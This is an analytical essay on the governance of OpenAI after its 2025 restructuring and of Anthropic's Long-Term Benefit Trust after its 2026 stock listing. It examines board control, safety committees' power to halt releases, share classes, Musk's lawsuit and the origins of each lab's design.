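Delaware issued a statement that it did not object to the final deal. California signed a contract, its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which it agreed not to object. The two states' terms overlap, but California's are more detailed.

The Foundation controls the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC, through special Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove all the directors. Alder's guardian had a similar power through a single share, but could elect only a majority of Alder's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its business or create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares. Selling ordinary stock will shrink the Foundation's 26% stake without weakening its control. Only the Foundation's board can decide to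 give up the Class N shares.

Both states' terms give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but do not describe the power to remove them as "sole". This leaves open whether other stockholders could also remove a director. They could not choose the replacement, but the threat of removal might make a director more cautious about upsetting them.

A second group of terms requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the balancing of interests Delaware ordinarily requires of a public benefit corporation, but it covers less than OpenAI's 2019 agreement with investors, which put the mission first in everything.

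The two duties will be hard to separate because California's memorandum doesn't define a safety issue, and a launch date can affect both safety and money. Even a director who considers only the mission doesn't have to put safety first. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the best way to fulfil the mission was to make AI services broadly available, and a director who agrees with him could approve a hasty release for that reason, without considering profit.

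The strongest safety power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee already had this authority before the restructuring, under a board decision of September 2024. The states kept the committee in the Foundation and made its powers harder to remove quietly, since the Foundation must notify California before making any material change to them.

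California also gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, the loss of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. Anthropic's trustees had only five days' notice of a sale in 2024.

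Some of the lesser terms may also prove useful. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both sides, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, as Google did from its pledge on weapons.

All this depends on officials being willing to enforce it. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, quoted Jennings saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A future attorney general might be less willing to sue, or might agree to weaker terms, but would have no money at stake, unlike an ordinary PBC's stockholders.

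### What replaced the profit cap

When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All shareholders now own the same kind of stock and gain in proportion to their holdings.

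Under the old rule, the nonprofit received whatever was left after investors and employees reached their caps. Suppose those caps totaled $300 billion (a made-up figure, since OpenAI negotiated caps separately). The table compares what the nonprofit would get from different total payouts, leaving out the warrant and any new shares.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit under the old rule | Nonprofit with 26% |
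|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $520 billion |

The new rule is better for the nonprofit if payouts stay below about $405 billion, and worse above that. The Foundation has exchanged a claim on enormous success for a more dependable share of ordinary success. It also gets its wealth sooner, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. (Bret Taylor chairs both boards.)

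The warrant is supposed to give back some of what the Foundation lost. It provides extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant", so outsiders cannot work out how much of the loss it would cover.

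The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interest in the company and received far too little for it. Whether that is right depends on how likely enormous profits were. Somebody who expected AGI to earn trillions would value the old claim at much more than $130 billion, and OpenAI's founders had created the profit cap because they thought such profits were possible. But the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, and Delaware had its own adviser, which are good reasons to doubt that this was theft. Still, the advisers had to value an unprecedented event, and a modest change in its estimated probability would have changed their valuation a great deal.

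Altman gave a different reason for dropping the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. Competition does make extreme profits less likely, but that also makes a high cap easier for investors to accept. His argument is stronger for the later investors, whose caps were so low that ordinary success might have reached them.

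The Foundation's incentives have also changed. When the deal closed, a 10% fall in the company's value would have cost it $13 billion on paper, more than half of its initial commitment to charity. Its directors owe their duty to the mission and can accept such a loss, but they will be aware of it when they consider halting a release. The warrant adds to the temptation to favor growth because it rewards the Foundation only if growth is exceptional, a fault it shares with the old profit cap.

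### The same people on both boards

At first the Foundation had eight directors: Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation can replace that board, but this power means little in practice if seven of the Foundation's eight directors would have to replace themselves.

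The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, although they had to take him back. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore went too far when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the grounds that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals, but that directors who also sit on the company's board would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

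OpenAI defends shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and directors who receive the company's papers should know much more about what it is doing. Sharing directors does less harm on safety questions, where both boards must follow the mission, than on questions of money. For instance, the company must give the Foundation free access to its technology and staff when the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, but nearly all of its members would also be responsible for the company's costs.

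California asked for annual training to remind shared directors that their duties are to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the directors who oversee it.

A staff of its own would help the Foundation more. In March, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation was hiring people to run its grants, finances and operations, and was still looking for an executive director. None of the new jobs he described involved supervising OpenAI Group. Several of the people taking them had worked at OpenAI, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who would lead the programme on AI resilience. They may be excellent choices for grantmaking, but they do not give the Foundation's directors an independent source of information about the company.

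### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most important exception to the overlap. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee and may not sit on the company's board, so he does not have a director's duty to consider stockholders. He can still attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives everything the board regularly gets, along with any extra information it receives about safety and security.

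Both states also wanted the Foundation to add, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

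According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, Christiano has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. This public criticism makes him hard to dismiss as an appointee friendly to the company, and OpenAI gave him a seat on its safety committee without being required to.

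Kolter and Christiano are the two directors outside the company's board that Delaware asked for. It is less clear that Christiano's appointment satisfied California. Under California's wording, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this required someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025 to leave the company's board, and Christiano was not a director then. California may well be happy with a newcomer who knows so much about AI safety. But the literal reading required one fewer director shared between the two boards, and adding Christiano did not reduce that number.

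More directors now serve on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, joined both boards earlier in 2026, according to the Foundation. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation as having a veto over new models. But management decides first under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

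The two arrangements are compatible, since a committee can overrule a chief executive, but who has to act determines what happens when the committee is doubtful or divided. A release will be delayed if OpenAI needs the committee's consent for each model, but will go ahead if the committee has to intervene to stop it. California's memorandum supports both readings. It gives the committee power to halt a release, and it also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company with "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California was to receive a copy of that contract, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

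OpenAI's founders discussed a stronger consent rule in 2015. The present committee is not publicly known to have halted a model, so outsiders don't know how it would behave when a halt was expensive. Kolter and Christiano cannot be sure of a majority on it, because any other members come from the Foundation's board, whose members are nearly all company directors too.

Critics have also noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Earlier filings described building AI that "safely benefits humanity", while a later one gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter had used almost the same words as the later filing since 2018, so the change is smaller than it looks. Delaware's officials still describe the mission as including safe development, and the company must follow the Charter's principles, several of which concern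 safety. The wording still has some legal importance, because directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and a mission that mentioned safety would give them less room to argue that a risky release was worth it.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI could have settled whether the nonprofit had betrayed its purpose by building a business. He asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind the for-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also wanted Altman off the board.

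On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as well as his claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

The dispute about timing was over when the alleged breach took place. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, and he filed the case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he sued too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up the for-profit company in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. His account of the caps is doubtful, because Altman still described the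 capped-profit structure as OpenAI's current one in May 2025.

The jury did not decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached one. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, insisted that the result was "not a technical decision", and he was right to the extent that the jury had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, but no court has ruled on whether that comparison is fair.

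Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There is no known ruling from that court. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. If he won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

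The verdict leaves the attorneys general free to act. California reserved all its rights in the memorandum, and its agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information.

### A stock market listing

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported the same day that the company had not decided when to go ahead. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" "given everything happening with safety". He said he was happy to wait while OpenAI worked on safety with governments and the rest of the industry.

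Altman presented the delay in going public as a benefit of nonprofit control. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he told Ma (2026) that OpenAI had long put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He may mean it, but less than two years earlier his company had proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The delay is also a poor test of the structure, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to wait. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its listing, war with Iran had unsettled the markets, and OpenAI was reportedly already leaning towards a delay in June.

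A stock market listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because new stockholders would buy ordinary shares and the Foundation would keep its Class N shares and its right to appoint every director. OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus, which should answer some open questions, such as who else can remove a director. Stockholders could also sue more easily, because Delaware's ownership threshold for suing is lower for listed PBCs. Directors who halted a model for safety reasons could still cite their duty to consider only the mission.

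The share price would also react immediately to each of the committee's decisions. If the committee halted an important model and the shares fell 10% the next morning, employees, investors and the Foundation would know how much money the halt had cost them long before anyone could tell whether it had prevented any harm.

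## Has Anthropic's trust restrained the company, and can it after the stock market listing?

Anthropic went public in November 2026, when OpenAI had not yet listed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was then three years old and was not publicly known to have prevailed in any disagreement with the company's founders. The Trust kept its right to elect most of the directors after the listing, but the founders gained a guaranteed majority of ordinary shareholder votes, and employees gained a possible say over one of the Trust's seats.

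### A board majority for 38 days

The Trust gained the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors in November 2024 but was slow to use it. Its first appointee, Jay Kreps, was already on the board by then. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, came next. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had also worked in Donald Trump's White House, joined on 13 February 2026. On 14 April, seventeen months after gaining the right, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

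Outsiders had trouble checking the count because Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that the Trust had. After a suggestion from Zach Stein-Perlman, he thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as one of the Trust's directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who elected each director from the company's certificate of incorporation. Common stockholders elected two directors (Dario and Daniela Amodei), investors with preferred stock elected one (Yasmin Razavi), and the Trust elected the other four, who must therefore have included Liddell. This account is more convincing, but Anthropic could have settled the question by saying in its announcement who appointed him.

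The board had meanwhile grown from five seats to seven. With only three, the Trust would have lost its majority without anyone repealing a rule. Anthropic avoided this by giving the Trust a fourth seat. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the final prospectus, dates the Trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026.

Kreps stepped down on 22 May, 38 days after Anthropic announced the majority, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His departure left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the certificate in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter, so he would usually have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed that summer.

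The seat was still empty in late October, five months later. The trustees, who had the right to fill it, apparently saw no urgency, perhaps because they expected no serious disagreement with the founders. But a vacancy is easiest to fill when no one is contesting it, and a board can need its majority at short notice, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

### Trustees who left

Of the five original trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah remains, and he now chairs the Trust. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The other trustees at the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.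 The fifth seat was vacant.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a trustee only briefly. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, when he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He later left the Trust to become an executive at Anthropic. Kingston, writing after Bernanke had joined, listed only three trustees.

The Trust's rules bar trustees from owning a stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who might want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and Anthropic may well benefit from an executive who knows what worried the Trust. Still, he went from overseeing the company to working for it within a year. Many governments make officials wait before they join a company they have regulated, and a similar wait would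 have removed the doubt about his independence as a trustee.

Critics have worried more about the trustees' expertise. Stein-Perlman wrote that it would be "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust's two AI safety experts had left and no other specialists had replaced them, while the Trust was also appointing board members from outside the field. Kingston thought the remaining trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of AI. The one partial exception he noted was Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity.

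Stubbs's arrival only partly answers this criticism. A physicist should be good at questioning technical claims, but Stubbs is known for studying the expansion of the universe. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the October version of its prospectus, still describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees at the listing was known mainly for work on AI safety.

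The trustees may not need a background in AI if their only job is to choose good directors. They do not test models, and a former central banker probably knows more than most AI researchers about resisting pressure. But they have to choose people who can tell whether management's safety claims are true. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Both have run or helped run very large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry has to prove that its products are safe before selling them. Neither has a background in AI safety research, so they will depend heavily on the company's staff or on experts they hire.

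### The safety policy and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It replaced a commitment to halt development if its models' abilities exceeded its means of controlling them with nonbinding roadmaps. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety practices, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which put it in the same "weak" category as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

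Anthropic argued that if a careful lab paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead. It took a similar position when it filed to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), who also blogs as thezvi, concluded from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow the most advanced AI development by itself and that it thought any slowdown had to cover the whole industry. This is a reasonable argument about what would make the world safer, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it promised to stop anyway.

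This seems to be one of the "key junctures" for which Anthropic designed the Trust. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before making changes, so the trustees probably knew about the change in advance. They are not known to have objected or replaced any director over it.

The Trust's directors were not yet a majority in February. According to Anthropic, they became one when Narasimhan joined in April. That is a weak excuse for the trustees, who had been entitled to a majority for fifteen months. If they had strongly opposed the new policy, they could have filled their seats and asked their directors to vote against it. Most likely they accepted Anthropic's argument about rivals or did not think the old promise was worth defending.

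In the same month, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic a few days to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's managers made that decision in public, and the Trust said nothing. Trustees who act by electing directors can do little about an ultimatum that expires within days. They also had no obvious reason to step in, because management was already holding to its principles. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up revenue and anger a government over something they cared about, but it does not show whether the trustees would have resisted if Amodei had given in.

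In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Trust reportedly encouraged the limited release, which is the closest thing to a case of it influencing the company. This suggests the trustees heard about an important decision in time to comment on it, a chance OpenAI's directors didn't have before ChatGPT's release. But encouragement is weak evidence of restraint, since Anthropic's managers had their own reasons to worry about a model that could help hackers. To know whether the trustees changed anything, one would have to know what the managers planned before speaking to them.

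### Who bought the shares

The listing closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares from the company and some existing holders at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. After fees and payments to the existing holders, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

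Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general voting rights, and neither do Amazon's and Google's much larger holdings. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google 13.4%, slightly less once the underwriters had used their option to buy extra shares. Suppliers' contracts also set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used such rights to pressure the company.

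The sale may even have slightly reduced suppliers' influence. Google had promised up to $20 billion more in financing if Anthropic met certain conditions, and its $10 billion purchase used up half of that. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as its chips reached delivery targets, and it paid $2.5 billion early. Anthropic now has both sums without having to meet the conditions first.

But Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. The $117 billion would comfortably cover that first year but only about 13% of the total. Paying the rest depends on continued sales growth or more financing. A trustee who thinks a model should wait six months will be arguing with people who have to pay for computers they ordered on the assumption that there would be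 no such delay.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Most shareholder decisions, including the election of three directors, go to a general vote in which only Class A and Class F shares count.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
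| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Class A holders can own nearly all the voting stock, but even if they all vote together, the founders can defeat them in any general vote by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more Class A shares does not change these percentages. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, but Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say in how the Class F share votes.

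Class N shares turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the open market, the buyers could vote, but more people would share the same 49.9% of the vote.

The employees' shares are the most unusual part of the design. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the Trust's four directors is "designated". If the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. Zinner's account of the final prospectus also describes an extra approval requirement for one of the four seats.

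The Trust's power over the board helped Anthropic put a founder on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, and it used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei. She can therefore take part in deciding whether to contest the Trust's choice of a director who will oversee her.

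The October prospectus justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It said that the arrangements for replacing the special shares later would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic had also long worried about powerful AI falling into authoritarian hands, which is less likely if nobody can buy the company without the founders' consent. The founders could add that they turned down the Pentagon, which investors who had just paid $83 a share might have been less willing to do.

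Mowshowitz objected that the founders would largely run Anthropic as long as they kept their special share, and that together with the employees they could overrule the Trust. The division of board seats supports his objection. The founders choose three directors and the Trust can freely choose three, so the designated director can break a tie between them. The Trust has the advantage of making the first choice for that seat, but it can't be sure of a majority if the committee and the employees keep rejecting its candidates.

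### If the Trust wants a new chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade their four directors, who could outvote the other three if they all agreed. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote would not help Amodei in that board vote.

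If one of the four refuses, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. The published accounts describe no obstacle to this for three of the seats. If the designated director refuses, the nominating committee can put the removal to an employee vote. The trustees could avoid that vote by accusing the director of misconduct, but a director who refuses out of a good opinion of the chief executive has not committed misconduct.

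The employees would probably back a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They would also have a financial reason to avoid a public fight over the chief executive, which would hurt the share price the same day. The summary in 凤凰网 compares the new rule with the events at OpenAI and suggests that Anthropic has formalized this kind of employee power.

A vote gives employees a way to object without threatening to destroy the company, and the trustees would know in advance that they had to explain themselves. But the committee decides whether to hold the vote. Employees who agree with the trustees, or who want to stop management from releasing a dangerous model, have no known way to call one themselves.

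If a vacancy left the Trust with only three directors on the board, a vote to dismiss Amodei as chief executive would tie at 3 to 3 and fail. The trustees would first have to fill the seat, and if it was the designated one, they might have to win over the employees before the board had discussed his dismissal.

Even if the trustees removed Amodei as chief executive, he might stay on the board. The founders could use their general votes to keep him there, where he and two other directors of their choice would oversee his successor. The founders could also leave and take colleagues with them. The trustees would need a successor whom the staff would accept, which OpenAI's directors failed to find.

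### If shareholders want the Trust gone

凤凰网 reports that after the founders' special share has gone, 85% of ordinary shareholders' votes can end the Trust, and the Trust can also end its own role if the board approves. It does not say whether shareholders can use the 85% vote sooner or, if so, whether the founders' 50.1% would count towards it.

Before the listing, the founders and two groups of investors could also override the trust if a majority of each group agreed. A listing normally turns investors' preferred stock into ordinary shares, and this route does not appear in the published accounts of the new structure.

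If the founders' special share counts toward the 85% vote needed to end the Trust, the public cannot end it alone, because it holds only 49.9% of the votes. The founders, with 50.1%, could end it by winning another 34.9%, which is about 70% of the Class A votes.

If only Class A shares count, the founders still come close to a veto, since just over 15% of the votes can defeat a measure that needs 85%. The seven founders each owned about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in all. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the total as non-voting shares. That leaves at most about 11.3 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own about 15%. Their holding will shrink as they give their stock away, to about 3% if they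 keep a fifth of it, but by then they would need only one or two large funds on their side.

Investors are therefore very unlikely to end the Trust against the founders' wishes. That weakens Jesse Fried's case for the override, because the trustees now have more reason to fear the founders, whom the Trust was supposed to oversee, than the investors.

The Trust's rules were still hard to inspect shortly before the listing. loops found nothing in the September certificate that let shareholders override the Trust without its consent, and concluded that this power must be in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published. loops also asked for the Voting Agreement, a separate contract that might oblige the Trust to choose directors in a certain way. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article,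 reported that the Trust's rules were still undisclosed.

The listing slightly strengthens the position of shareholders who want the Trust to do more. They now need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each, to sue over Anthropic's mission. A charity or a few worried employees could afford that, though they would still have to overcome Delaware's safe harbour for directors.

### If the founders disagree

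The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split evenly over a candidate for one of the three general seats. If 70% of the Class A votes support the candidate, 70% of the Class F votes do too, and the candidate wins. But if one of the candidate's three supporters among the founders switches sides, the four opponents form a majority and can defeat the candidate however the public votes.

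When all seven vote, a yes-or-no question always produces a majority. A deadlock can happen only if someone abstains or leaves, or if there are three or more options. Public shareholders will therefore rarely get this chance, and when they do it will be for reasons they can't control. A deadlock also doesn't affect the Trust's four seats.

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. The founders can also give it up ten years after the listing. Public shareholders would then elect the three general directors, while the Trust kept its four. The board would also split into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. KSL points out that companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, and that most big American companies now elect every director annually so that shareholders can respond faster.

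Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would make the choice of trustees more important than it seems today. The Class T share has no expiry date, and trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing another trustee, but Zinner does not describe any right for the committee to refuse one. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the Trust's independence.

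### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic's board has the legal power to stop a model's release, as any company's board does. It is much less clear whether managers have to ask the board before releasing one. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on a release. Without such a requirement, managers decide, and the directors have to learn of the danger and step in.

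The Wall Street Journal's article describes the Trust as able to block important company decisions. Popular AI found that the prospectus filed four days later expressly denied the trustees any authority over strategy. Both may describe the same arrangement. Under the September certificate, loops reports, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the action, or replace directors who would not. That could block a transfer in practice if the trustees had a working majority on the board and enough time. As loops describes it, the notice requirement does not mention the ordinary release of a new Claude model to customers.

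OpenAI has a clearer rule, since its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee might have a similar power under its internal rules, but the published accounts give only its name and its two members.

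## Was each design really a response to the failure before it?

A common account is that these labs' founders saw a specific failure at an earlier lab and chose a rule because it would have prevented that failure. This account fits OpenAI's original nonprofit fairly well and Anthropic less well. For the labs that came after the board crisis, it is only a reasonable guess.

### What would count as evidence

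The best evidence would be a document, written when the rule was adopted, in which the founders name the failure as their reason. Later interviews are weaker evidence, because by then the founders know which parts of the story turned out well for them. The failure also has to come before the rule, and the rule should match it. A founder who thought a lab had released a model too early, for example, should have chosen a rule about releases.

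Choosing a popular legal form is weak evidence that a lab was responding to an earlier lab's failure, even if the failure came first. If founders with quite different complaints all set up public benefit corporations, we can't tell much from that choice about what any one of them had learned. An unusual rule that requires its founders to give something up is stronger evidence.

| Link | Documents from the time | Does the rule match the failure? | Are the dates in order? | Grade |
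|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind to OpenAI's nonprofit | Emails naming Google and DeepMind | Yes, if the failure was the sale to Google | Yes for the sale, no for the ethics board's failure | Strong |
| OpenAI to Anthropic's PBC and Trust | Few, and none on OpenAI's structure | Partly | Yes for distrust of OpenAI's managers, no for the board crisis | Moderate |
| Board crisis to founder control at Thinking Machines Lab | None public | Yes | Yes | Plausible |
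| Board crisis to Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing | A statement about commercial pressure | No, it fits OpenAI's product launches better | Yes | Weak |

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders objected to Google's ownership of DeepMind, and a nonprofit lab was a good answer to that objection. They can't have been correcting the failure of DeepMind's oversight, because most of that failure had not happened yet. Altman proposed a nonprofit lab in May 2015, three months before the only known meeting of DeepMind's ethics board and twenty months before Google first turned down Project Mario.

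Musk also had a more personal reason. He later told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once a close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Making OpenAI a charity would keep its technology away from Page, but it would not make anyone else more careful.

The most explicit argument for a governance rule based on a feared failure came in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever resisted Musk's demand for control. Writing to Musk, who was still their most important donor, they reminded him that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis and concluded that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. No comparable document from any other lab is public. But the failure they cited had not happened, since neither Hassabis nor anyone else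 had built AGI.

The claim fits the capped-profit company of 2019 much less well. Jesse Fried told Gioino that OpenAI "didn't choose its arrangement except for the initial nonprofit structure". He said that once OpenAI needed investors, it could only do the best available under the constraints of being a charity, and that nobody ever thought the for-profit arm was ideal. Fried and Reiter add that OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required the charity's directors, or people they appointed, to run the company. On this view, the 2019 structure was a response to OpenAI's own earlier choice to start as a nonprofit.

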